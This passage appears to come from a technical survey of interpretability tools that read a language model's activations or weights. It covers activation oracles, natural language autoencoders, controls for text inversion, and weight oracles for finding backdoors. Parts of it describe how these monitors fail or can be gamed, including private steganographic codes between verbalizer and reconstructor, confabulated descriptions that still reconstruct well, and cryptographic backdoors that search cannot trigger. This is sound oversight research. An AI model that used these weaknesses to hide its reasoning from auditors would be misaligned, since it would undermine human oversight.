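A cheaper option is to label directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. A direction is not tied to a single passage, so there is no input text to recover. Karvonen and colleagues collected about 45,000 automatically written explanations of such directions for roughly $1,000 and turned each into four yes/no questions. Because the results were mixed, they did not use this data to train the final oracle. The explanations are also only a proxy for what a direction represents, since they are based on the passages where it is active.

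The last option is to take answers from the target model's later behaviour, which *Predictive Concept Decoders* also uses as its training signal. Bauer and colleagues ran the target model on problems and saved its written reasoning. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each piece of reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on it. Every example therefore requires a run of the target model and a call to a strong language model, and depends on Claude's judgement of what the activations might contain.

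An interpreter could also use text inversion to predict the target model's later behaviour. Apart from the randomness of sampling, what a model writes next depends only on the text so far and its weights. An interpreter that starts as a copy of the target model could therefore recover the text and continue it as the target would. This is much harder than looking up an instruction, and the interpreter has to do it within the length of an answer, so it is less likely to learn this shortcut, but it still could. An oracle trained on the original model can't do this with the invented people, because its weights don't contain the facts.

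When Bauer and colleagues replaced the LatentQA dataset with these questions and changed nothing else, their overall score rose from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change. They had also used a newer model to write the questions, so some of the gain may come from better-written questions rather than resistance to text inversion.

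## Does the interpreter read the model's state, or recover the prompt and guess?

An interpreter can answer correctly without reading the target model's state. It may recover the prompt from the activations (text inversion) and guess the answer from that, or it may rely on prior knowledge without using the activations.

Researchers use three controls to tell these explanations apart. One is a text-only reader, an ordinary language model that receives the target model's input and the question but no activations. If this reader does as well as the interpreter, the test can't establish whether the interpreter reads anything beyond the text, since reading the model's state and guessing from the prompt can produce the same answers.

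A no-activation baseline runs the interpreter with nothing inserted at the placeholders. Whatever it still gets right comes from the question and its own weights. If it scores lower than it does with the activations, they were contributing information, though that information may be only the wording of the prompt.

The strictest control changes the target model's state but keeps the tokens the same at the point the interpreter reads. Researchers can do this by fine-tuning the model, adding a vector to its activations, or changing earlier text. If the interpreter's answer then changes to match the new state, the tokens at that point can't be the reason. Changing earlier text is the weakest version, because the interpreter could be recovering that text from the activations. None of these controls shows whether the target model uses the information that the interpreter reports.

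### Questions that the text already answers

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran the text-only control on the subject-attribute tasks that Pan and colleagues had used to compare LIT with probes. They call information privileged if someone can get it by looking inside a model but not by prompting it. They used two models with 8 billion weights each, Llama-3.1 and Ministral, both as targets and as interpreters. The text-only reader was the same model without interpreter training.

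| Method | Input | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations of all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text-only reader | The text itself | 0.64 | 0.68 |

These are average accuracies over six tasks. LIT named an athlete's sport more accurately than the Llama text-only reader (0.84 to 0.76) but was less accurate at naming a dish's country of origin (0.45 to 0.58).

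The interpreter and the text-only reader tie on these tasks, so the results, including LIT's 32-point lead over linear probes, are not evidence that the interpreter reads the model's state. Li and colleagues argue that an interpreter with privileged information should have beaten the text-only reader. That seems too strong, because the target model and the text-only reader have the same knowledge here, so even an interpreter that read every answer perfectly from the activations would have scored about the same.

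To check whether text inversion is feasible, they also trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 activations. Given the activations of every token, it reproduced new texts almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlapping wording. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from these reconstructions alone, and its average accuracy was again 0.64.

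Reconstruction from a single activation was much worse, with a BLEU score of 13 at best. The output kept the sentence's structure but got details wrong. For example, a team's move to Pizza Hut Park in 2005 became a move to the Emirates Stadium in 2005. Giving an interpreter only one activation therefore makes text inversion harder. Even so, answers based on these reconstructions matched Patchscopes on half the tasks.

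### Facts that are only in the weights

The invented people in the previous section follow PersonaQA, a design by Li and colleagues. The original has 72 people with six attributes each. The target model learns these facts through fine-tuning and then receives only a sentence with the person's name. The interpreter has never encountered these people.

The dataset has three versions. In the plain one, the attributes suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled one, he comes from France and likes skiing. The fantasy version has people like Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and whose favourite sport is Zephyrball.

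In the plain version, LIT named the right country for 72% of people, compared with 36% for the text-only reader, but its accuracy fell to 3% in the shuffled version and 0% in the fantasy version. On the other five attributes, it scored between 0 and 8% with shuffled facts and 0% with fantasy ones. LIT was mostly guessing from the name, since its answers from the shuffled model's activations matched the original attributes better than the ones the target model had learned. Patchscopes reached 24% on sports and 27% on board games in the shuffled version, but it gets one try for each layer of the interpreter, and there are few common sports and board games to choose from.

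A later test shows more directly that the interpreter can answer from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues made a larger dataset about people in a fantasy world, with at most ten possible values per attribute, so random guessing would score at least 10%. They taught an interpreter about this world and gave it activations from the original Llama, which had never encountered it, so the activations could not contain these people's attributes. The interpreter still gave the dataset's answer in 27% of cases on average.

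These results don't show that LIT misses information that the activations contain. The fine-tuned models could complete most sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", but their activations on "My name is Gravos Brixuna" may not encode that person's favourite sport. On the larger dataset, a probe trained on the target model's activations averaged only 25%, which suggests that these activations hold little of the information.

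Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with their activation oracles. The original dataset was not public, so they used the 100 people described earlier, whose attributes are shuffled. On the three open models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained interpreter and about 14% for one trained on the full mixture. When the oracle only had to choose between two answers, it clearly beat both Patchscopes and an interpreter trained on system prompt questions alone.

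Accuracy was much higher on Claude Haiku 3.5, at 35%. But the smaller training mixtures did about as well as the full one on that model, so the more varied data doesn't explain the result. The researchers suggest that Claude may have learned the facts differently, or that the difference comes from how they trained its oracle. For example, they used activations from only one layer of Claude and trained the oracle to predict earlier tokens but not later ones.

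It is hard to say whether 14% is a poor result because nobody knows what a perfect reader would score. Often only three to five people share an attribute, which is too few to train a probe. Karvonen and colleagues point out that probes reached only 25% on the related dataset, and that the target models answered yes/no questions about the same facts at close to chance. If the activations rarely contain a person's favourite sport, 14% could be a good share of what can be recovered from them.

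The 5% baseline may also be too low. An untrained interpreter is probably worse at giving a short, sensible answer, so training could raise the score by making the oracle better at guessing popular foods and sports. Running the trained oracle on the same questions without activations would measure how much of the gain comes from better guessing.

### The same words over different states

PersonaQA relies on artificial fine-tuning, whereas *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a 2026 ICML paper, mostly tested situations that arise in ordinary use. The researchers designed three tasks in which paraphrasing nearby text would not help, and the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Qwen3 models scored at or near chance on all three. An informal write-up, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes the experiments, most of which used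 Qwen3-32B.

In one task, the researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and a version missing information the model needed. For example, one complete problem gave a swimming pool's length and width (25 metres by 10 metres), and its incomplete version gave only the floor area. Qwen reasoned through both versions, and its reasoning showed clear confusion on the incomplete ones. The researchers picked 54 short, neutral phrases from the reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing any information.

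The critical comparison used a run of Qwen on the incomplete problem, with the words at the chosen point replaced by the exact words from the complete one. The oracle therefore received activations for the same tokens in both cases, but Qwen had the missing information in only one.

| Problem given to Qwen | Words at the chosen point | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Qwen's own | 59% |
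| Incomplete | Qwen's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete problem | 57% |

When the words were identical, the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. The percentages imply that the one changed verdict moved in the wrong direction, from "missing" to "not missing". The oracle also never named the missing information, though the write-up's summary reports one success.

The oracle apparently detected neither the confusion nor the text that caused it. The two problem statements differed, so an oracle that recovered the statement from the activations could have noticed the missing dimensions. But the activations at such bland phrases may contain little information about the confusion or the text. A probe trained on the same activations could show whether they contain any.

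The test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, did include a probe. The researchers found about 200 moral dilemmas on which Qwen changed its answer from A to B when the user hinted at a preference. Its written reasoning then supported B without mentioning the user. They gave the oracle Qwen's activations from ten prompts with the hint and ten without, and asked it questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?"

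The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random sycophantic case above a random non-sycophantic one, so chance is 0.5. With activations from the whole reply, the oracle scored 0.60 (0.55 in the summary), which chance could easily produce with only 20 prompts. The oracle scored 0.55 at predicting whether Qwen was about to answer A or B.

A probe on the same activations scored 0.77, but this is only weak evidence that the oracle missed information in them and that a better interpreter would have succeeded. The researchers tested the probe on its own training examples, so it may have memorized them, and they say the score is probably too high. Also, because Qwen answered A without the hint and B with it, the probe could have separated the two groups by detecting which answer the reasoning favoured, without detecting any deference to the user.

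The last task was arithmetic. Qwen had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the number from activations taken before the answer began. The oracle kept giving "10" or "12", even for 1 + 1 and for problems whose correct answers were 138 and −8,369. Qwen may not have worked out the longer sums by that point, but that is unlikely to explain the failure on 1 + 1. The researchers did not check whether the correct number was among the oracle's next most likely answers, so a fixed preference for certain numbers may have hidden some real information.

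### Why a model changes course

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "Wait" and go back over a step. The preceding text often gives no reason, so an oracle that could explain these interruptions would be useful. The researchers collected 2,300 interruptions from Qwen's reasoning, choosing ones where the text didn't make the reason obvious. They gave the oracle the activations of a few tokens around each one.

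About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, roughly 100 of the 2,300 remained. A text-only reader got none of 181 cases right when given just the words at the chosen tokens, and 51 right when also given the original problem. The oracle was clearly using the activations, but these scores don't show whether it got anything from them beyond nearby words.

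To test this, the researchers edited Qwen's earlier reasoning so that it would backtrack for a different reason, but kept the words at the tokens the oracle read the same. In one case, Qwen had checked that 17 × 23 = 391 using an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked only the last digit. The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to doubts about the result "beyond the last digit". But the phrase "units digit" came just before the tokens the oracle read, so the oracle could have recovered that phrase and guessed the reason from it.

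The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 edited cases, each time repeating a keyword from just before the chosen tokens. In five cases it gave the same answer as before, and in two it changed to another wrong answer. This looks like text inversion. However, a word next to the interruption often gives the true reason for it, and in those cases an oracle that read the reason from the model's state would use the same word.

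### Answers without any activations

The no-activation baseline made the most difference in a study of censored topics. Qwen3 models have learned facts about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests that they deny or refuse to discuss. The researchers hoped an oracle could detect when a model was withholding such facts. The oracle seemed to work at first, since it distinguished sensitive topics from harmless ones every time.

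But the oracle starts as a copy of Qwen3, with the same factual knowledge. Across three topics, it detected censorship in five of nine cases with activations and in seven of nine without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen given the conversation also detected it in five. The difference between five and seven means little with so few cases, but there is no sign that the activations helped. The researchers suspect that interpreter training had loosened Qwen's learned restrictions, making the oracle more likely to discuss these subjects. An auditor who saw only the answers the oracle gave with activations could easily have thought the information came from the target model's activations.

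### How far the negative results reach

The study's samples are small: 25 problem pairs, 20 prompts about moral dilemmas, 15 edits and three censored topics. All the tests use one family of released oracles. The researchers say they may have evaluated the oracles wrongly or used them for the wrong things. They present the results as evidence against the current oracles, not against the approach.

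They expect better training data to fix much of the problem. This data could include texts from models' own reasoning and examples that train the oracle to indicate when it can't answer. Bauer and colleagues have since retrained oracles with some of these changes but describe the improvement in capability as marginal, so the data may be only part of the problem.

The study also found cases where the oracles did better. On 15 multiple-choice questions about why Qwen was backtracking, the oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a text-only reader, a difference of about three questions. The reader also had only a couple of words, such as ". Wait", while the oracle's activations carried information about all the earlier text, so text inversion could account for the gap.

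The steering result is harder to explain as a guess from the prompt. The researchers added a vector for the concept of pirates to Qwen's activations. At higher strengths, Qwen started talking like a pirate. At a low strength, its reply to a question about its day was almost the same as without steering, and a language model that read the reply detected nothing unusual. The oracle, however, described Qwen as contemplating "the mysteries of the sea". Neither the prompt nor the reply mentioned the sea, so the oracle must have got this from the added vector. But this is one example with one concept, and the researchers had added the signal themselves.

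There is similar evidence on a larger scale for natural language autoencoders. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used three fine-tuned versions of each of four language models. The versions had learned to hint at the word "moon", "ship" or "snow" without ever saying it. They gave all three versions the same prompt, which contained none of these words, and used an interpreter trained only on the original model.

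At the tokens that all three versions shared, the interpreter named the version's own secret word in 12 to 25% of its descriptions and another version's word in at most 2.8%. Text inversion can't explain this, because the text was the same, and neither can the interpreter's own knowledge, because it doesn't include which version produced the activations. PersonaQA was designed to test for this kind of result but mostly didn't show it. One plausible reason is that a model trained to hint at "moon" needs that word throughout the conversation, while a model that has just read "My name is Ahmed Hassan" doesn't yet need his favourite sport.

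## Can an interpreter be trained without labels?

The labels described so far are facts about a text, and researchers hope that they are also facts about the activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead checks a description against the activation itself. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the original's information, even if nobody knows what that information is. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Such an explanation may not be true, and much of the research on NLAs concerns the gap between accurate reconstruction and truth.

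### The round trip

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of a language model. The target model stays fixed and supplies activations from one layer, two-thirds of the way up in their main experiments. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$, and the reconstructor turns $z$ into a predicted activation $\hat{h}(z)$. Training reduces the squared distance between the two vectors, averaged over many activations and over the descriptions that the verbalizer might write for each:

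$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

The verbalizer always gets the same prompt, a request for four or five snippets of text describing a vector. The researchers multiply the activation by a large constant, then substitute it for one word's vector in the prompt. They suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it, but they haven't studied this closely.

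The reconstructor receives the description in a prompt that presents it as text to summarize. It has only the target model's layers up to the one whose activation it must predict, and a learned linear map turns its last vector into the prediction. The researchers scale all activations to length 1 before comparing them, so conveying an activation's length doesn't improve a description's score.

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

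$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{V}$$

Here $V$ is the average squared distance between the activations and their mean. If $V$ is 0.80 and the reconstruction error $L$ is 0.24, the FVE is $1 - 0.24/0.80 = 0.70$. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always predicted the mean would have an error of 0.80 and an FVE of 0. The NLAs in the paper reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8. One that the researchers released, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, has an FVE of 0.752 on the training data, according to its Hugging Face model card.

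FVE measures how close the reconstructed activation is to the original, so a fact that barely changes the vector has little effect on the score, even if the target model's answer depends on it. An FVE of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that the description contains 70% of the facts in the activation.

### Why the two halves train differently

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. It takes a finished text and outputs a vector. A small change to its weights moves that vector slightly, so the gradient shows which changes would bring the vector closer to $h$.

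The verbalizer's weights affect the error only through the tokens it samples. Tokens are discrete, so a tiny change to the weights usually leaves the text and the error unchanged, and no gradient passes back through the text. The researchers therefore use reinforcement learning. They sample several descriptions, see which ones lead to better reconstructions, and train the verbalizer to produce those more often.

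Take the activation at the end of "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the first line of a couplet. Suppose the verbalizer writes four descriptions, with these invented scores:

| Description | Squared error | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playful verse, next line likely to end in "rabbit" | 0.16 | −0.16 | +1.4 |
| Humorous poem about food | 0.28 | −0.28 | +0.2 |
| Story about a gardener | 0.32 | −0.32 | −0.2 |
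| News report on vegetable prices | 0.44 | −0.44 | −1.4 |

The reward is the negative of the error. The mean reward is −0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.10. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each description's advantage $A_i$, which for the first is $(-0.16 + 0.30)/0.10 = 1.4$. Leaving out some refinements, the update then moves the verbalizer's weights $\phi$ in the direction

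$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} A_i \, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(z_i \mid h)$$

This makes the first description much more likely and the last much less likely. Because the advantage applies to the whole description, it also reinforces any false details in the first one. The same training step also updates the reconstructor, using regression to predict $h$ from each of the four descriptions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the negative logarithm of the error as the reward. They had introduced the logarithm to limit the influence of a few extremely long activations, but scaling activations to length 1 now does that anyway. In informal tests, training without the logarithm was slower but produced considerably better-written descriptions at the same FVE.

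### The warm start

The loss does not require the description to be in English, or even readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the target model, training was unstable, and some early runs ended up producing garbled text while the FVE went up.

They therefore train both the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries first. They cut passages off at random points, save the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the features that a language model would rely on most to predict the next words. One passage about Korean history stopped at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary mentioned the unfinished name of the Joseon dynasty, the formal style of the chronicle and the cabinet meeting about to be described. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the summary. This warm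 start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning then raises.

An NLA trains without labels only in its second stage. The first stage uses Claude's summaries as labels, and Claude sees the passage but not the activation, so it has to guess how the target model interpreted the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces "unknown biases". They used mostly web-style text for this stage because chats would lead Claude to speculate about an assistant's thoughts, which might do more harm, but they did not study the question carefully. At least the style of the summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, persists throughout training.

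During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the text readable. It grows as the verbalizer's output becomes less like that of its warm-started version:

$$\beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\phi(z \mid h) \,\Vert\, p_{\text{init}}(z \mid h)\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions over descriptions are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages gibberish because the warm-started version would almost never write it. It presumably also helps preserve any biases from the summaries.

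### Others who had the idea

Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design, called Consistency Lens, in 2023. Chalnev built one independently of Anthropic and described it in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (2026). He compares it to translating a sentence into another language and back, which should return roughly the original.

Chalnev trained two LoRAs on Qwen3-8B, one to describe activations from the middle layer and one to rebuild them from the descriptions. His warm start used about 50,000 examples of LatentQA questions and context prediction instead of summaries. He then ran 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning with four candidate descriptions per activation, much as in the example above. His reward was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. For vectors of length 1, the squared error is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so rewarding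 low squared error would rank descriptions the same way. He reached a similarity of about 0.8, or a squared error of about 0.4.

The descriptions tended to keep the structure of a passage but change the details. In a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, the activation at "She" produced a description of Sarah giving away marbles. On sums such as "4 * 7 =", the model mostly answered 5, 10, 12 or 15 whatever the question, much like the activation oracle in the arithmetic test described earlier. This time, a linear probe at the same position was used to check whether the activation held the answer, and it identified the first digit correctly every time on medium-difficulty problems. The model had therefore left out information that was in the activation, even though it reconstructed activations fairly well.

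### Private codes and copied text

Two kinds of description could get a high reward while being useless to a reader. The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they might develop a private code in which odd word choices or the order of the points carry information the reader can't see. This is called steganography. Alternatively, the verbalizer might copy the target model's input. The reconstructor is itself a version of the target model, so reading the same text would put it in nearly the same state. Chalnev thinks this makes the pressure towards copying especially strong.

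Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for codes by rewriting the descriptions and measuring how much the FVE fell. Paraphrasing should break a code that depends on the wording, and shuffling the points should break one that depends on their order. Paraphrasing, shuffling and translating into French all caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. The reconstructor therefore relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

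Two other rewrites reduced the FVE substantially. One condensed the description to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. The gap may also have widened late in training. The researchers expected the FVE to fall because both rewrites delete information. That fully explains the drop for the condensed version. The drop for the coherent version is harder to dismiss as lost information, because it suggests that the reconstructor uses contradictions that a sensible reader would ignore.

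An example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) may show how this could happen. The passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gave it variously as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. These names are wrong and contradict each other, but their spellings resemble the right one, and a reconstructor could perhaps use that resemblance.

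The tests also can't detect a code carried by the text's meaning. If a false statement about a king regularly stood for some other property of the activation, it would still stand for that property after translation into French. Subhash Kantamneni, a lead researcher on the NLA paper, has said it would be reasonable to try adding such rewrites to training as a precaution.

Descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from the input, but they can't reproduce all of it, because they have fewer than 500 tokens and the training passages are longer. They could still copy the most recent text, which may be most of what the reconstructor needs. Chalnev found that his descriptions usually reflected only the words just before the activation, except at full stops, where they were more like a summary of the sentence.

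### Do the descriptions become more informative?

Training rewards only reconstruction, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions also become more informative. They used five tasks with known answers, including answering classification questions about a passage, working out a user's gender or occupation, and saying whether a symbol in a long multiple-choice test marks the right or wrong options.

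Scores improved during training for all three Claude models the researchers tried, but some gains were small. Classification accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%, so the warm start on Claude's summaries had already produced nearly all of the score. The researchers suggest that the activation may not contain the missing answers, the test may be noisy, or some information may be hard to put into words.

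They add that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five tasks. The results are therefore useful for comparing one NLA with another, or the same NLA at different stages, but they can't show that an NLA reads anything beyond the text. FVE also doesn't work well for comparing NLAs of different models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three but the best scores on four of the five tasks.

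Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found a clearer gain with a stricter test. They had a language model answer a question about a passage twice, first from the description of that passage and then from the description of a very similar passage with a different answer. For example, the passages might be "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question might be who lent the book. If the descriptions mention only that a book was lent, they make the correct answer equally probable, and the score is zero. After the warm start, the right description made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the wrong one did, and after a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, about three to eleven times. Reinforcement learning seems to add details specific to the passage, not just a better sense of its topic.

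The writing gets worse at the same time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw its quality decline steadily and were not surprised, because nothing rewards good writing. Lek and colleagues found more contradictions, unclear wording, repetition and unsupported claims as reconstruction improved. A later section covers the unsupported claims.

Learning to reconstruct activations might also teach a model a general skill at reading them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their Opus 4.6 verbalizer on the LatentQA dataset to answer questions. It did better than a plain copy of Opus with the same fine-tuning. But the verbalizer from before reinforcement learning sometimes did better than the later versions, and a model trained only to reproduce the preceding tokens was often just as good and took less compute to train.

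Another advantage of an NLA over a question-answering interpreter is that nobody has to think of a question. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. An auditor would probably not have thought to ask about Russian, and asking would have suggested an answer to the interpreter.

### Starting from false summaries

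If the warm start shapes the descriptions, an NLA might mainly repeat Claude's guesses. Zhang and Turner (2026) tested this in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* by corrupting the guesses. They used Anthropic's released code on Qwen2.5-7B with a fifth of the usual documents, and their NLA with uncorrupted guesses reached an FVE of 0.70.

The researchers first added a sentence to every summary, borrowed from the Roman senator Cato, saying that Carthage must be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbalizer ended every description with it. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of 780 steps. The researchers then had Claude write a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. The share of descriptions mentioning Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. Descriptions have a length limit, so words that don't help the reconstructor take up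 space that more useful words could fill.

One experiment used summaries in which Claude had been told to make every statement false. If reconstruction depends on true descriptions, the resulting NLA should have either failed or learned to produce true ones.

| | True summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
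| Claims true of the passage, after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the passage, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the bad warm start came to reconstruct activations almost as well as the normal NLA, but over 99% of its claims remained false. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less truthful. A high FVE is therefore poor evidence that a description is true, and training on reconstruction doesn't reliably correct a bad warm start.

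The false descriptions still contained some accurate information, however. Both Claude and the trained NLA nearly always quoted the passage's last words correctly, even when Claude was told to make everything up. For a passage about strength training that broke off at "exer", the NLA's description wrongly mentioned a book, but it was about exercise routines and identified the fragment. Most of the information the reconstructor uses seems to be in the description's last paragraph, which is about the final token. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of each summary, it reached an FVE of 0.67. They also suggest that the false claims may vary with the passage in regular ways that the reconstructor learns to decode, and paraphrasing wouldn't break such a code.

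Zhang and Turner caution that they used one small, fairly old model and little data. The Opus 4.6 NLA produces many more true claims, especially about a passage's theme, although its FVE is lower, at 0.61.

### Changing the recipe

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) designed tests closer to what an auditor needs. One uses facts that Qwen3-8B seems to pick up from a text but can't report reliably: a blogger's age group, the period when a book appeared, and an essay writer's native language. They asked Qwen for these facts in 32 wordings. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of four to eight activations than when given the text itself.

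Here the interpreter finally beats a text-only reader that is the same model as the target. This doesn't quite rule out text inversion, because the verbalizer could be recovering the passage and then analysing it better than ordinary Qwen. The facts are in the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 finds them there much more accurately than Qwen does, and the verbalizer has been trained extensively to characterize texts. But the result does show that an auditor can learn things from an NLA that the target model won't provide.

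Another test is about why Qwen gave a wrong answer. The model is given 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If it chooses the wrong option, a judge has to predict from the NLA's description whether the answer changes when the mark is removed. The similar task in the original paper is to identify what the marks indicate, which is a fact about the text rather than about what the model would have done without them.

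They then changed the method in several ways. The standard NLA reads one layer, but information may be clearest in other layers. On six models trained to keep a secret word, the standard NLA named the word more reliably from early layers than from layer 24, the only layer it was trained on. Their new verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers, along with a weighted average of the activations at earlier tokens. The reconstructor still predicts only layer 24.

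They also added a short final stage in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. This improved accuracy substantially but made the interpreter somewhat less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges.

The combined recipe did better on most tests, but not on those for the blogger's age or the effect of the misleading mark. The activations may contain little information about either.

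In a separate experiment, an NLA was trained on averages of up to 256 neighbouring activations so that one description could cover a longer stretch of text. Averaging makes a secret word harder to find, because it shows up mainly at the start of the assistant's turn. But it makes invented facts in Qwen's replies easier to detect, as long as the average doesn't extend beyond the invented part.

Longer training did not always help. All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at finding secret words and injected concepts, but got worse at identifying a book's period or the method Qwen used on a maths problem, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the NLAs may replace details useful to an auditor with details that help more with reconstructing the vector.

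Lek and colleagues show that useful information may not reduce the squared error at all. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ or $(0, -1)$, and the description correctly says that it is horizontal, which rules out half the possibilities. If the reconstructor then guesses $(1, 0)$, its squared error is either 0 or 4, for an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. No other guess of length 1 does better in either case, so the description earns no reward.

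An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy vector lies between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the description "horizontal" identifies the original as $(1, 0)$, so the description is now rewarded. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in informativeness, with fewer writing defects and a smaller rise in unsupported claims. Its reward still depends only on predicting the activation, so a false phrase can be rewarded if it helps with the prediction.

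## Can a network read another network's weights instead?

The interpreters described so far read activations, so they can miss a behaviour that appears only on inputs that nobody thinks to try. The standard example is a backdoor, where someone trains a model to behave normally unless the prompt contains a trigger, such as a code or an odd phrase. The weights must contain the backdoor in some form even when the trigger is absent.

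Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) argue in *Weight Oracles* for reading weights directly, because an auditor who can only run a model has almost no chance of finding some backdoors. They cite Draguns and colleagues, who used cryptography to build backdoors that no efficient search method can trigger. It is an open question whether an auditor who reads the weights would do better, and Kabra and colleagues leave these backdoors to future work.

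### One function, many weight lists

Weights are harder to use as an input than activations, even for a tiny network. Take one with a single input $x$, two hidden units and one output:

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Listing the network's two incoming weights and then its two outgoing ones gives $(2, -1, 3, 5)$. Swapping the hidden units changes the list to $(-1, 2, 5, 3)$, but the function is the same sum with its terms in a different order. Both versions output 6 at $x = 1$ and 5 at $x = -1$. An ordinary network that takes such lists as input won't treat these two as equivalent unless it learns to.

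The incoming and outgoing weights have to be swapped together. If we swap only the incoming weights, we get $(-1, 2, 3, 5)$, which defines a different function that outputs 10 at $x = 1$.

Larger networks have the same symmetry because, as *Equivariant Deep Weight Space Alignment* (2023) explains, the nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on each hidden unit separately. If $P$ is a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector, then $\sigma(Pz) = P\sigma(z)$. Reordering the rows of the first weight matrix $W_1$ and the columns of the second, $W_2$, therefore changes nothing:

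$$(W_2 P^\top)\,\sigma(P W_1 x) = W_2 P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1 x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$$

Ten hidden units have $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ equivalent orderings. Two hidden layers of ten units have about 13 trillion, because each layer can be reordered independently. To handle this, researchers trained early weight-reading networks on reordered copies of the same network, a form of data augmentation, but these copies can cover only a tiny fraction of the orderings.

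### Building the symmetry in

A better solution is to design the reader so that the order can't matter. A function $F$ is invariant if reordering its input leaves the output unchanged, and equivariant if reordering the input reorders the output in the same way. Writing $g$ for a reordering and $w$ for the weights, these conditions are

$$F(g \cdot w) = F(w) \quad \text{(invariant)}, \qquad F(g \cdot w) = g \cdot F(w) \quad \text{(equivariant)}$$

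A prediction of a network's accuracy should be invariant, but the reader's intermediate layers should be equivariant so they can track individual weights without depending on the weights' positions in the list.

For a single matrix $X$ whose rows and columns may each be in any order, an equivariant linear layer needs only four learned coefficients. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) credits networks for such matrices to Hartford and colleagues (2018). Each new entry combines the old entry, the sum of its row, the sum of its column and the sum of the whole matrix:

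$$Y_{ij} = a X_{ij} + b \sum_{k} X_{ik} + c \sum_{k} X_{kj} + d \sum_{k,l} X_{kl}$$

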